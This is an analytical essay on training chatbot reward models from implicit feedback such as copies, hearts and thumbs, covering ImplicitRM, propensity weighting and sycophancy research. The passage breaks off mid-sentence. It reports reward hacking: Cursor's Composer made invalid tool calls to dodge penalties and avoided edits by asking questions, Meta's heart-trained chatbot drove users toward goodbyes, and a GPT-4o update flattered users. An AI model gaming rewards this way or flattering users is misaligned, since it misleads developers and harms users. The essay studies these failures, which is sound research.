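The chance that a satisfied user copies, *a*, is hard to find. With thumbs, a developer can at least calculate the overall chance of a vote from the log. They can't calculate *a* that way, because nobody knows which of the silent users were satisfied.

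### How ImplicitRM works

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a method called ImplicitRM that estimates v and a together. It treats a copy as the product of two hidden quantities, each either 0 or 1: the verdict and the action. This divides users into four groups. With v at 0.6 and a at 0.2, 1,000 users would divide as follows:

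| Group | Copies the response? | Users | Share of those who don't copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied and active | Yes | 120 | – |
| Satisfied and passive | No | 480 | 54.5% |
| Dissatisfied and active | No | 80 | 9.1% |
| Dissatisfied and passive | No | 320 | 36.4% |

An active but dissatisfied user is someone who would have copied the response if it had been better. The model assumes that, for a given prompt and response, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to be active.

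When a user copies a response, the group is certain. When a user doesn't, ImplicitRM calculates the probability of each remaining group from its current estimates:

P(satisfied and passive | no copy) = v(1 − a) / (1 − va)

P(dissatisfied and active | no copy) = (1 − v)a / (1 − va)

P(dissatisfied and passive | no copy) = (1 − v)(1 − a) / (1 − va)

Two small neural networks predict v and a from the prompt and response. Each learns from a loss that uses the group probabilities in place of the missing labels:

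satisfaction loss = −[w_v · log v + (1 − w_v) · log(1 − v)]

action loss = −[w_a · log a + (1 − w_a) · log(1 − a)]

The weight w_v is the probability that the user was satisfied, and w_a is the probability that the user was active. Both are 1 after a copy. In the example, w_v is 0.545 and w_a is 0.091 without a copy.

For each batch of data, the method predicts v and a and works out the group probabilities. It then holds those probabilities fixed while adjusting each network slightly to reduce its loss, and repeats with new predictions. This is a gradual version of the expectation-maximisation method used for clicks. Bekker and colleagues had proposed a very similar procedure in 2018. As with clicks, estimates that are already right don't change.

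### One copy rate, many explanations

The paper proves that the satisfaction loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss a developer would get from users' true verdicts. The proof assumes that the group probabilities are correct. But the developer can't know that 54.5% of the silent users were satisfied without already knowing v, which is what the reward model is supposed to learn. The theorem for clicks also assumes correct propensities, but a search engine can measure those separately by moving results.

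The copies can't correct a wrong starting point. Each row of this table predicts a copy rate of 0.12, and ImplicitRM's updates would leave all four unchanged:

| Satisfied users (v) | Satisfied users who copy (a) | Silent users assumed to be satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 54.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 9.1% |
| 1 | 0.12 | 100% |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0% |

If both estimates start at 0.5, they fall together and settle at about 0.35, the square root of 0.12. The two losses are symmetric, so swapping the names of the two networks would not change training, and nothing in the losses makes one network learn satisfaction and the other action.

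This example considers one response alone, but a real network has to fit many responses at once, which rules out some combinations. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, call separating the two factors "clearly impossible in general", but prove that it is possible under the strict condition that each factor is a logistic function, meaning a weighted sum of the features passed through a sigmoid. The data then determine both functions, but not which function belongs to which factor. A developer would learn that one factor is 0.6 and the other 0.2, but not whether 60% of users were satisfied or only 20%.

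To settle this, Furmańczyk and colleagues assume that the function for the true class has larger coefficients in total. That would be hard to justify for copies, since whether a response contains code could affect copying more than any feature affects satisfaction. The proof also doesn't cover ImplicitRM's networks, which have hidden layers and can therefore fit many more shapes than a logistic function can.

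Ecologists have had the same trouble with wildlife records. According to *A machine learning method for estimating the probability of presence*, to estimate the probability that a species is present, they need either a strong assumption about the shape of the probability function or outside information, such as how common the species is. In that paper's simulations, a well-known method that relied on the function's shape worked well only when the function met a further condition and the sample wasn't small.

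Search avoids the problem because examination depends on rank and the same page can appear at several ranks. Chen and colleagues explain that if every result has its own bias factor, a model can give every result a relevance of 1, attribute all the differences in clicks to examination, and still predict the clicks perfectly. ImplicitRM's action network receives the same prompt and response as its satisfaction network, so in effect every response has its own bias factor.

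### Results on simulated copies

The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three datasets, using ratings of helpfulness in HelpSteer, overall quality in UltraFeedback and severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF as the true verdicts. They split the ratings at the median into positive and negative, simulated the copies, and left the test ratings untouched. The two networks sat on top of a language model with frozen parameters.

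The table gives R², the share of variation in the true labels that the predictions explain. A model that always predicts the average scores 0. The last two rows show versions of ImplicitRM with one part disabled.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| NNPU, a standard positive-unlabelled method | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
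| SelectMix, a method for noisy labels | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| ImplicitRM, all silent users assumed dissatisfied | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| ImplicitRM, action network frozen | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.65 |

ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three datasets, although SelectMix had a smaller average absolute error on two of them. NNPU achieved most of the improvement on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback while assuming that *a* is the same for every response.

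The simulation may explain why that assumption did so little harm. It made satisfied users active with probability 1 and dissatisfied users active with probability 0.5, which contradicts ImplicitRM's assumption that the two are equally likely to act. This doesn't affect the copies, because dissatisfied users never copy, even when active. Satisfied users always act, so every good response gets a copy at first. All the missing copies came from a second step, in which the researchers hid copies at random until a chosen share remained. As described, this step gives every good response the same chance of keeping its copy, so labels are selected completely at random. The experiment therefore doesn't test the case ImplicitRM was designed for, in which some good responses attract far fewer copies than others.

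R² can also improve when a model gets no better at separating satisfaction from action. Suppose half of all responses are good, good ones get copied half the time, and bad ones never do. An uncorrected model would predict satisfaction of 0.5 for good responses and 0 for bad ones, which ranks them perfectly but gives an R² of only 0.5. Another model might split the copy rate evenly, assigning good responses 0.71 for satisfaction and 0.71 for action, because the two multiply to about 0.5. Its R² would rise to 0.83 with the same ranking, but both estimates would be wrong, since satisfaction should be 1 and action should be 0.5.

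One of the disabled versions of ImplicitRM assumes that all silent users were dissatisfied. This makes w_v 1 for a copy and 0 otherwise, so the satisfaction loss is identical to the uncorrected model's loss. Yet this version scored 0.45 on UltraFeedback, compared with 0.15 for the uncorrected model. That gap is about four-fifths of the full ImplicitRM's advantage over the uncorrected model on that dataset. Unless the experiment differed from its description, something other than the loss, such as the training settings, must have caused it.

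Freezing the action network also lowered the scores, which the researchers take as evidence that the chance of acting varies between responses. But even if that chance is constant, the scores could have dropped because the frozen network's estimate of it was poor.

The choice of language model probably raised every method's scores. The frozen model was already a reward model, according to the description published with it, sfairXC's *FsfairX LLaMA3 RM v0.1* (2024). Its benchmark scores are close to those of a model that Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, trained on a mixture of preference data that included all three datasets, so the frozen model had probably learned from explicit ratings of much the same responses. However, ImplicitRM's advantage didn't depend on this. It raised R² on PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.48 to 0.75 with Qwen3-8B as the frozen model, and from 0.42 to 0.69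 with LLaMA2-7B.

The researchers also varied the share of good responses that were copied from 10% to 90%. ImplicitRM had the highest R² throughout, but its lead over the uncorrected model on UltraFeedback shrank from about 0.65 to 0.10 as copying became more common. Real signals can be much rarer than the lowest rate tested. Users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about one message in a thousand, so if half the messages pleased them, only 0.2% of good messages got a heart.

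### Training chatbots on the scores

The researchers then used reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train two small chatbots, and used another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to judge whether the chatbots' replies to harmful requests were safe. Qwen2.5-7B trained with ImplicitRM gave safe replies to 92.6% of HarmBench requests, compared with 83.8% with the uncorrected reward model and 90.6% with the best other method. On WildGuardMix the figures were 88.3%, 76.5% and 84.1%.

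These gains suggest that ImplicitRM improved the ranking of responses as well as the level of the scores. The training method, GRPO, compares several responses to the same prompt, so multiplying all their scores by the same number would make little difference. But the tests did not measure whether the chatbots remained useful, so a chatbot that refused every request would have got a perfect score.

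The simulated copies also differed from real ones in this setting, because only the safer responses could be copied. Someone who asks for malware is more likely to copy a working program than a refusal.

### What could supply the missing restriction

Bekker and colleagues suggest letting the chance of a label depend on fewer features than the verdict does. A developer might assume that a, the chance that a satisfied user copies an answer, depends only on the kind of request, such as coding or small talk. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) shows that the developer can find a for each kind if it includes some recognisable cases certain to be positive. If the best coding answers satisfy everyone and users copy them 20% of the time, then a is 0.2, and an answer with a copy rate of 0.12 satisfied 60% of users. If the best answers satisfy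 only 80% of users, then a is 0.25, and the same answer satisfied 48%.

When a depends only on the request, raw copy rates rank responses to the same prompt correctly. The correction can still help a reward model that learns from many prompts. Without it, the model may learn to favour code even when someone has asked for sympathy, because users copy responses with code more often.

The restriction fails when one response to a prompt is better suited to copying than another. Suppose a user asks how to rename a hundred files, and one response gives a command to paste while another explains which menu to open. The first has a copy rate of 0.12 and the second has a copy rate of 0.04.

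Showing a larger copy button to a random tenth of users wouldn't separate satisfaction from the need to copy. If the larger button doubles both rates, to 0.24 and 0.08, the command still gets three times as many copies. The developer learns how much the button affects copying, but not whether more people liked the command or more people needed to paste it. Moving a search result works better because the position-based model assumes that examination varies only with rank, whereas copying varies with the user's need to paste the text as well as with the button.

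A developer could instead train only on requests where satisfied users almost have to copy the response, such as drafts of emails to send from another program. The value of a would then be high and probably similar across drafts. But people also copy poor drafts to fix them, and ImplicitRM assumes that every copy shows approval. The paper lists such noisy copies as a problem for future work.

The timing of copies is also evidence. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) studies patients who may have a disease but whose records end before a diagnosis. It explains that without a model of when diagnoses happen, it is hard to tell who has the disease from who is likely to be diagnosed, especially when the same features affect both. A chatbot developer could likewise use the usual delay before a copy to estimate how many users would have copied after the log ended. This wouldn't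 identify satisfied users who had no need to copy, because they would never copy, however long the log ran.

Records of how far users read could explain some of the silence. Chang and colleagues recorded the furthest character that each worker reached. The same record for a chatbot's users would show when someone never got to the code at the end of a response. But a user who read the whole response and copied nothing may have either liked or disliked it.

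The most direct remedy is to collect some verdicts that don't depend on copying, either by surveying users at random or by using a small set of reliable labels, as Pan and colleagues do to correct noisy feedback. If 60% of surveyed users are satisfied with a certain kind of coding answer, and the copy rate for such answers is 0.12, then a is 0.12/0.6 = 0.2. As with thumbs, each kind of response would need its own survey. Chang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that asking for feedback too often can make users less satisfied.

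## When the response changes the chance of a vote

A survey can show how often satisfied users vote, but only for the chatbot they used at the time. Once a developer trains the chatbot on votes, it writes different responses, which people may vote on at different rates. A ranker fixes a page's position before anyone sees the page, whereas a chatbot's words help determine whether the conversation ends and whether anyone votes.

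### Two routes from response to vote

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effect. For search, an arrow runs from position to examination, and arrows run from both examination and relevance to the click. Another arrow runs into position, because the ranker puts promising pages near the top. But no arrow runs from a searcher's judgement of a page back to that page's position. Developers can remove the arrow into position by shuffling the results, which doesn't change the pages themselves.

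In the diagram for a chatbot, the response affects the vote by two routes. It affects the user's verdict, which affects the vote. It also affects whether the conversation ends, and people are more likely to vote as they leave. A reward model trained on raw votes learns the combined effect, though the developer wants it to learn only the first. Shuffling can't remove the second effect, because the words that close the conversation are part of the response.

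In an extreme case, the response can prevent any judgement from entering the log. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes this happening at Cursor, which makes a code editor. Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions. Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, and the developers originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded examples brought no penalty. Those responses had a propensity of zero because Composer's invalid calls caused them to be discarded.

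The developers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. They could do this because they knew which examples were missing and why. A company rarely knows this about the votes missing from its data when users don't vote.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues measured what happens when a company trains a chatbot on a signal of this kind. They chose hearts partly because hearts were correlated with continued use, although users left them on only about 0.1% of messages. New users whose share of hearted messages on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

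Their reward model, trained on a million examples, scored a message with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time. The 0.95 correlation between its scores and the rate at which live users gave hearts came from ten versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly to attract hearts, so the correlation couldn't show what such training would do.

To find out, the researchers trained three chatbots that differed only in how much weight training put on predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. For all three, a helpfulness score had a weight of 0.7 and a safety score had a weight of 0.3. The researchers then randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version received at least a million prompts.

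| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average predicted score | – | +18% | +33% |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the live gains run from about 1% to 19% and from 19% to 37%. The calculation assumes that prompts are independent, but one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. If the intervals accounted for this, the smaller gain might not be distinguishable from zero, but the larger one almost certainly still would be.

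The reward model correctly predicted that both versions would get more hearts, but Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. Since a Bradley-Terry score has no fixed zero point, the gaps of 0.07 and 0.25 points are easier to interpret than the percentages. If the gaps applied evenly to every prompt, annotators would prefer the original chatbot's responses about 52% and 56% of the time.

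Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions, such as whether the user needed anything else. When a user greeted the chatbot after some earlier conversation, one high-scoring reply said how nice it had been to chat and wished them a wonderful day. The version with the largest weight repeated its goodbyes mostly when the user's messages were unclear.

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. That word alone can't explain much of the 28% gain. If these messages kept their twofold advantage and nothing else changed, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Closing lines without "bye" and the chatbot's shift to a more cheerful tone may also have contributed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where users may have preferred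 the warmer tone. The experiment can't separate that preference from the effect of ending conversations.

Han and colleagues also tested whether a model trained on single reactions could learn to choose between two responses to the same prompt. They took a public dataset of paired responses, deleted one response from each pair at random, and trained on what was left. Accuracy was only about 3% lower than with full pairs. But the deletions were random, whereas with real hearts the wording of a response affects whether its label ends up in the data.

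### More hearts with no better responses

An invented example isolates the effect of closing turns. Suppose users leave hearts on 0.2% of closing turns and 0.1% of all others, and like every response equally. If closing turns make up 10% of messages, the overall heart rate is

0.1 × 0.2% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.11%

If the chatbot ends conversations sooner and closing turns rise to 20% of messages, the rate becomes

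0.2 × 0.2% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 0.12%

Hearts per message have risen by 9%, about as much as in Meta's milder version, though no response is better.

The total number of hearts can fall at the same time. If each conversation has one closing turn, the change means conversations have shrunk from ten chatbot messages to five. A thousand conversations used to produce 9 + 2 = 11 hearts and now produce 4 + 2 = 6. Meta measured hearts per prompt, so its results don't show whether hearts per conversation rose.

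### When correcting for the turn helps

A user who types "thanks, that's all" has ended the conversation before the chatbot replies. The reply will probably be a farewell, and the user may leave a heart on the way out. Here the turn is merely a setting, fixed in advance like a page's rank, and the developer can give it a separate term:

P(heart | x, y) = σ(θ_setting + r(x, y))

The first term can depend on the turn number and the user's last message, but not on the response. After training, the developer drops the first term and keeps r, as with the two-tower model for search.

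This works only if the log contains similar responses in different settings. If the chatbot has said goodbye only to users who were already leaving, we can't tell from the data whether the hearts came from the setting or the farewell. The reward model might then give a high score to a farewell in the middle of a conversation. A page that has always been at rank 1 presents the same problem.

The correction doesn't help when the response causes the conversation to end. Suppose a user says their day is going badly. One reply asks what happened, and 10% of users leave after it. Another offers good wishes, and 50% leave. If readers like the two replies equally and the heart rates are as before, 0.11% of users heart the question and 0.15% heart the good wishes. Both replies come at the same turn and follow the same message, so the setting term is the same for both and can't remove the difference.

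The developer could instead correct for whether the conversation ended, counting each heart on a last turn as half. Both replies then score 0.10%, which is correct if the ending changes only the chance of giving a heart. But people also end conversations because a reply has solved their problem.

Suppose a complete answer pleases 80% of readers and a partial one pleases 60%. Pleased readers leave a heart 0.2% of the time whether or not they stay, but 75% of those pleased by the complete answer leave, compared with 25% for the partial one. For every 100,000 readers of each answer:

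| | Hearts from users who leave | Hearts from users who stay | Total | Total with closing hearts halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete answer | 120 | 40 | 160 | 100 |
| Partial answer | 30 | 90 | 120 | 105 |

The raw heart counts rank the responses correctly, but the correction reverses the ranking. Across the whole log, the final responses in conversations may get twice as many hearts as other responses because satisfied people leave. A search engine can test the equivalent explanation by moving a page to a different position in the results, but a developer can't end a conversation at random without changing the response.

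A developer can still invite votes at random if it picks the turns before the chatbot replies. The response then can't influence who gets asked, although it can still influence who answers. As another safeguard, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. They expect a helpfulness model to give a high score to one goodbye when a user is leaving, but not to a string of them. This might limit the damage, but it wouldn't correct the bias in the votes.

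### The chance that the old chatbot wrote the response

A vote also depends on the logging policy, because users can vote only on responses that the deployed chatbot wrote. The chance that it would write response y to prompt x is a second propensity, μ(y | x). It matters when a developer wants to use old votes to judge a new chatbot, or to train a reward model that is accurate on the new chatbot's responses. If the new chatbot writes y with probability π(y | x), each verdict gets the weight

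π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

Suppose the old chatbot answered a prompt with a clarifying question 10% of the time and a full answer 90% of the time, while the new one would do each half the time. Votes on the clarifying question get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and votes on the full answer get 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If 80% of readers like the clarifying question and 60% like the full answer, weighting raises the average from 62% in the logs to 70%, which is what the new chatbot would achieve.

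When voting is optional, the developer must also divide by the voting propensity. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) uses both corrections in one doubly robust estimate of user satisfaction. It treats each reply as a choice of tool and style, so there are few options and each has a reasonable chance of appearing in the log. But the estimate can't distinguish two replies that use the same tool and style. It also evaluates each turn separately, so it doesn't measure how a reply affects the rest of the conversation.

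Whole responses are much harder to weight. A chatbot writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a particular 20-token response has a chance of about one in a million, and a 200-token response about one in 10^60.

Small probabilities would do no harm if the two chatbots always agreed, because the ratio would be 1. But small disagreements multiply. Suppose the old chatbot chose every token from two equally likely options, and the new one prefers one of them 55% to 45%. Each token then multiplies the weight by 1.1 or 0.9. The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight is 1.01 raised to the number of tokens, and dividing the number of responses by this gives the effective sample size:

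| Length of response | Average squared weight | Effective sample size from a million votes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 1.2 | 820,000 |
| 200 tokens | 7.3 | 137,000 |
| 1,000 tokens | 21,000 | 48 |

*The Cost of Mismatch* (2026) proves that the average squared weight can grow exponentially with response length. Developers often clip these weights too, which adds bias, as *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) notes. They can also use the geometric mean of the token ratios instead of their product. *VESPO* (2026) points out that responses of different lengths can then get the same weight when their true weights differ. If the geometric mean is 1.01, for example, the true weight is about 2.7 for a response of 100 tokens and about 21,000 for one of 1,000.

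Weighting cannot account for a response that the old chatbot never wrote, because there is no vote to weight. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) describes the same limit for rankers. Chatbots usually choose tokens with some randomness, so a response may have a positive probability. But if that probability is one in a trillion, a log of a million responses will almost certainly not contain it.

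*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that generating text costs much less than judging it. A developer can therefore have the new chatbot write responses and then score them with a model calibrated on trusted judgements. This avoids the ratio of probabilities, but the scoring model may be wrong about responses unlike those used to train or calibrate it. If it overrates one chatbot's style more than another's, it can rank the worse chatbot first.

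### Earlier lessons from machine translation

Researchers in machine translation faced these problems before chatbots were common. Commercial translation systems usually show only their most probable translation, so μ is 1 for that translation and 0 for every other. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) calculate in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* that a system with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and outputs of 100 tokens has 30,000^100 possible translations. For each source sentence, the log contains a rating for only one of them.

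Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017) proved in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* that, if ratings run from 0 to 1, a system trained directly on the weighted ratings can get the best possible score by giving probability 1 to every logged translation rated above 0, including poor ones. Self-normalisation prevents this, but the system can then get the best score by keeping one top-rated translation and giving probability 0 to everything rated lower. Nothing controls where the freed probability goes, so it may go to worse translations that nobody has rated. A model that predicts ratings for unseen translations solves this problem.

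Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, tested these methods on transcribed German talks. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, out of 100. Self-normalisation alone raised the score by 0.7 points, while adding predicted ratings raised it by 2.0. A system tuned on the human translations gained 2.8. Random logging did little better than logging only the most probable translation, perhaps because the same phrases turned up in many different sentences. However, the researchers computed the ratings from human translations, so every logged translation had an accurate rating.

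Real ratings were less useful. For *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) collected about 148,000 star ratings for 69,412 product titles that eBay had translated from English to Spanish. On a sample of 1,000 titles, users' ratings did not correlate with those of bilingual experts, though the experts didn't agree much with one another either. Training directly on the users' ratings gave a BLEU score of 28.2, the same as training on randomised ratings and no better than the original system's 28.4.

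Training the system to imitate the logged translations, whatever their ratings, raised the BLEU score to 34.5. Using only the five-star translations gave 34.4, and a random selection of the same size gave 34.2. The system had benefited from seeing product titles, not from the ratings. A signal from search was more successful. It rewarded words in a translated title that matched the query of a shopper who had clicked the title. This kept the score at 34.5 and made the translations match shoppers' queries better.

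In their 2020 overview, Kreutzer and colleagues recommended first learning a reward model from feedback, then using it to score new outputs, much as chatbot developers do now. They warned that nobody had yet measured how much bias this might introduce.

### Refitting after each round of training

Each round of training changes the logging propensity, because the new chatbot writes different text, and can change the voting propensity even for identical words. Suppose 0.4% of pleased readers left a heart on a farewell when most farewells followed the user's own goodbye. Each heart should then count for 1/0.004 = 250 pleased readers. After training, the chatbot says goodbye in the middle of conversations, and only 0.2% of pleased readers leave a heart. Each new heart should count for 500, so a developer who keeps the old weight will estimate half the true number of pleased readers.

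Developers therefore have to refit the voting propensities on each new chatbot's traffic. They should keep the original propensities for votes from earlier rounds. Refitting doesn't correct for the way a user's verdict affects their chance of voting, so developers also have to repeat any survey or random invitation they use to correct for that.

Reward models can also go out of date quickly. Nie and colleagues trained one on annotators' choices up to September 2024. It picked the preferred response in 73% of pairs from that month's batch, but only 56% to 58% in three later batches. When annotators chatted with the model themselves, accuracy fell from 61% to about 50%, no better than guessing. Adding new data restored most of the accuracy. The prompts and the product had also changed, so the chatbot's new responses may not account for the whole decline.

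In a live test, Nie and colleagues also compared training on prompts from conversations with the latest version of the chatbot with training on prompts from earlier versions. Training on the recent prompts raised activity per active user by 10.6%.

Cursor goes further by collecting new data almost continuously. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that their training formula is valid only for suggestions written by the model they are updating. The company therefore released a new version of its code-suggestion model and collected users' reactions every 1.5 to 2 hours. For Composer, the cycle took about five hours. When the model being trained wrote the responses, π equals μ and every logging weight is 1.

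A model can influence which judgements enter the log even when the data is fresh. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor's developers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Meta's chatbot, by contrast, asked fewer questions, because closing lines attracted hearts.

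## What votes measure after the bias is removed

Suppose every user votes, nobody presses the wrong button, and the developer knows every propensity. The corrected reward for a response is then the share of readers who liked it when they read it.

For a command that the user runs straight away, the preference that remains after correcting for position bias may be nearly all the developer wants to know. But users often can't check whether an answer is true, and they usually vote before they know how its advice will turn out. They may also like an answer because it helps them do something dangerous. People outside the conversation, such as a colleague the user is complaining about, have no vote.

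### Agreement wins even when everybody votes

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,604 participants, on how people respond to it. In the first, people read about a quarrel in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported the narrator or agreed with Reddit. In the second, people spent eight rounds discussing a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that either flattered them or didn't. The researchers assigned the versions at random and asked all participants for ratings, so voting habits can't explain the results.

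In both experiments, participants rated the flattering version about 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. After the live chats, they were also 25% more certain that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person less often. That person bears some of the harm but cannot vote on the response, so their voting propensity is zero.

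These are stated intentions, and people may act differently. The effect on willingness to make amends also appears in the version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which covers three experiments with 2,405 people.

People's preference for responses that agree with them is weaker across a wider range of topics. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how much the responses in three sets of human choices agreed with the user. The gap in this table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the response that agreed more with the user, minus the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

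| Who chose | Preferred more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred less agreeable | Gap | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors to Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Crowdworkers (HH-RLHF) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Much of the overall gap is harmless, because a chatbot should agree with a user who is right. The last column is more worrying, and it varies greatly between the three groups. The prompts and responses also differed, so differences between the people can't explain all of the variation. Still, of the three groups, Arena visitors had the strongest preference for agreement when the user was wrong, and they were judging answers to their own questions, as voters on a deployed chatbot do.

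Even a weak preference can have a large effect after training. The reinforcement learning objective, which is the average score minus τ times the KL divergence, has an exact solution:

π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/τ)

Excluding votes that were ties, Arena visitors chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry score gap of 0.36. Suppose a chatbot flatters the user in 10% of its responses to a prompt, and flattery raises the score by 0.36. With τ at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e^3.6, or about 37, so the chatbot ends up flattering the user in 80% of its responses.

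### Regret and praise for harmful answers

How a user votes can depend on when they vote. Sharma and colleagues examined votes on more than 500,000 Claude conversations. Conversations that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. But the share was well below average when users had already acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the chatbot had written for them. Many of these users expressed regret, while those with false beliefs mostly hadn't noticed anything wrong. Voting was voluntary, so differences in who voted may explain part of this pattern.

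Users can also sincerely approve of unsafe answers. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied written feedback in two public collections of chats. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random prompts. In examples the researchers read, some users praised the chatbot for going along with inappropriate requests. Inverse propensity weighting would only give a more accurate estimate of how common such approval is.

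### What OpenAI attributes to votes

The flattering ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 was a version of GPT-4o, then the default model. It also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On May 2, OpenAI gave what it called an early assessment, attributing the problem to several changes in combination:

| Change | OpenAI's assessment |
|---|---|
| New reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data | User feedback can favour agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift |
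| Better use of memory about the user | Memory made flattery worse in some cases, but there was no evidence of a broad effect |
| Fresher data | May have contributed in combination with the other changes |
| All the changes together | Weakened the primary reward, which had been holding flattery in check |

OpenAI still considers votes useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The company didn't publish the reward weights or the results of training without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much each change mattered. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, said more simply that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

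In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report OpenAI's internal conclusion that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. According to employees, the update had stood out in live tests because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that the updated model was too eager to validate users, but OpenAI released it anyway.

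OpenAI then went back to a version from March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. The reward added in April therefore can't fully explain the sycophancy, although earlier versions may have learned from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in other ways.

Some sycophancy may develop well before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each training stage. Models that had only learned to imitate text and example responses already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One model, OLMo 3, became much more likely to echo users' opinions in a later stage that rewarded answers a program could check. None of the three models was trained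 on live votes from a deployed chatbot, so the results don't show how much sycophancy such votes would add.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch over behavior problems even if users in live tests liked the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating, and that outside experts found it safer. Some users complained that it was cold. That October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to goals that included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

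### When reweighting would have helped

Whether propensity weighting could have prevented the problem depends on what the users who didn't vote thought. Suppose 10,000 people read a flattering reply and another 10,000 read a candid one. In each group, 2,000 are heavy users, who vote 5% of the time, and the other 8,000 vote 0.5% of the time. Within each type of user, those who like a reply are as likely to vote as those who don't.

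| | Flattering reply | Candid reply |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users who like it | 90% | 40% |
| Other users who like it | 50% | 70% |
| Positive share of raw votes | 79% | 49% |
| Positive share of weighted votes | 58% | 64% |

The flattering reply wins the raw vote only because the users who enjoy it vote ten times as often as the others, and weighting puts the candid reply ahead. But if 75% of the other users also liked the flattering reply, its weighted share would be 78%. Weighting would then accurately estimate a real preference for flattery, and a chatbot trained on that estimate would still flatter users.

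OpenAI hasn't said which of these cases was closer to ChatGPT's. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest the second, at least for personal quarrels. The rise in daily returns also suggests the second, because a company can count returns for everyone, including people who never vote. The public complaints after the release are evidence against it, but the people who complained were also a self-selected group.

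Weighting could also help if voters merely exaggerated a preference that other users shared. Suppose the primary reward favours the candid reply by 1 point, while the thumbs reward favours the flattering one by 2. If the thumbs reward has weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the candid reply leads by

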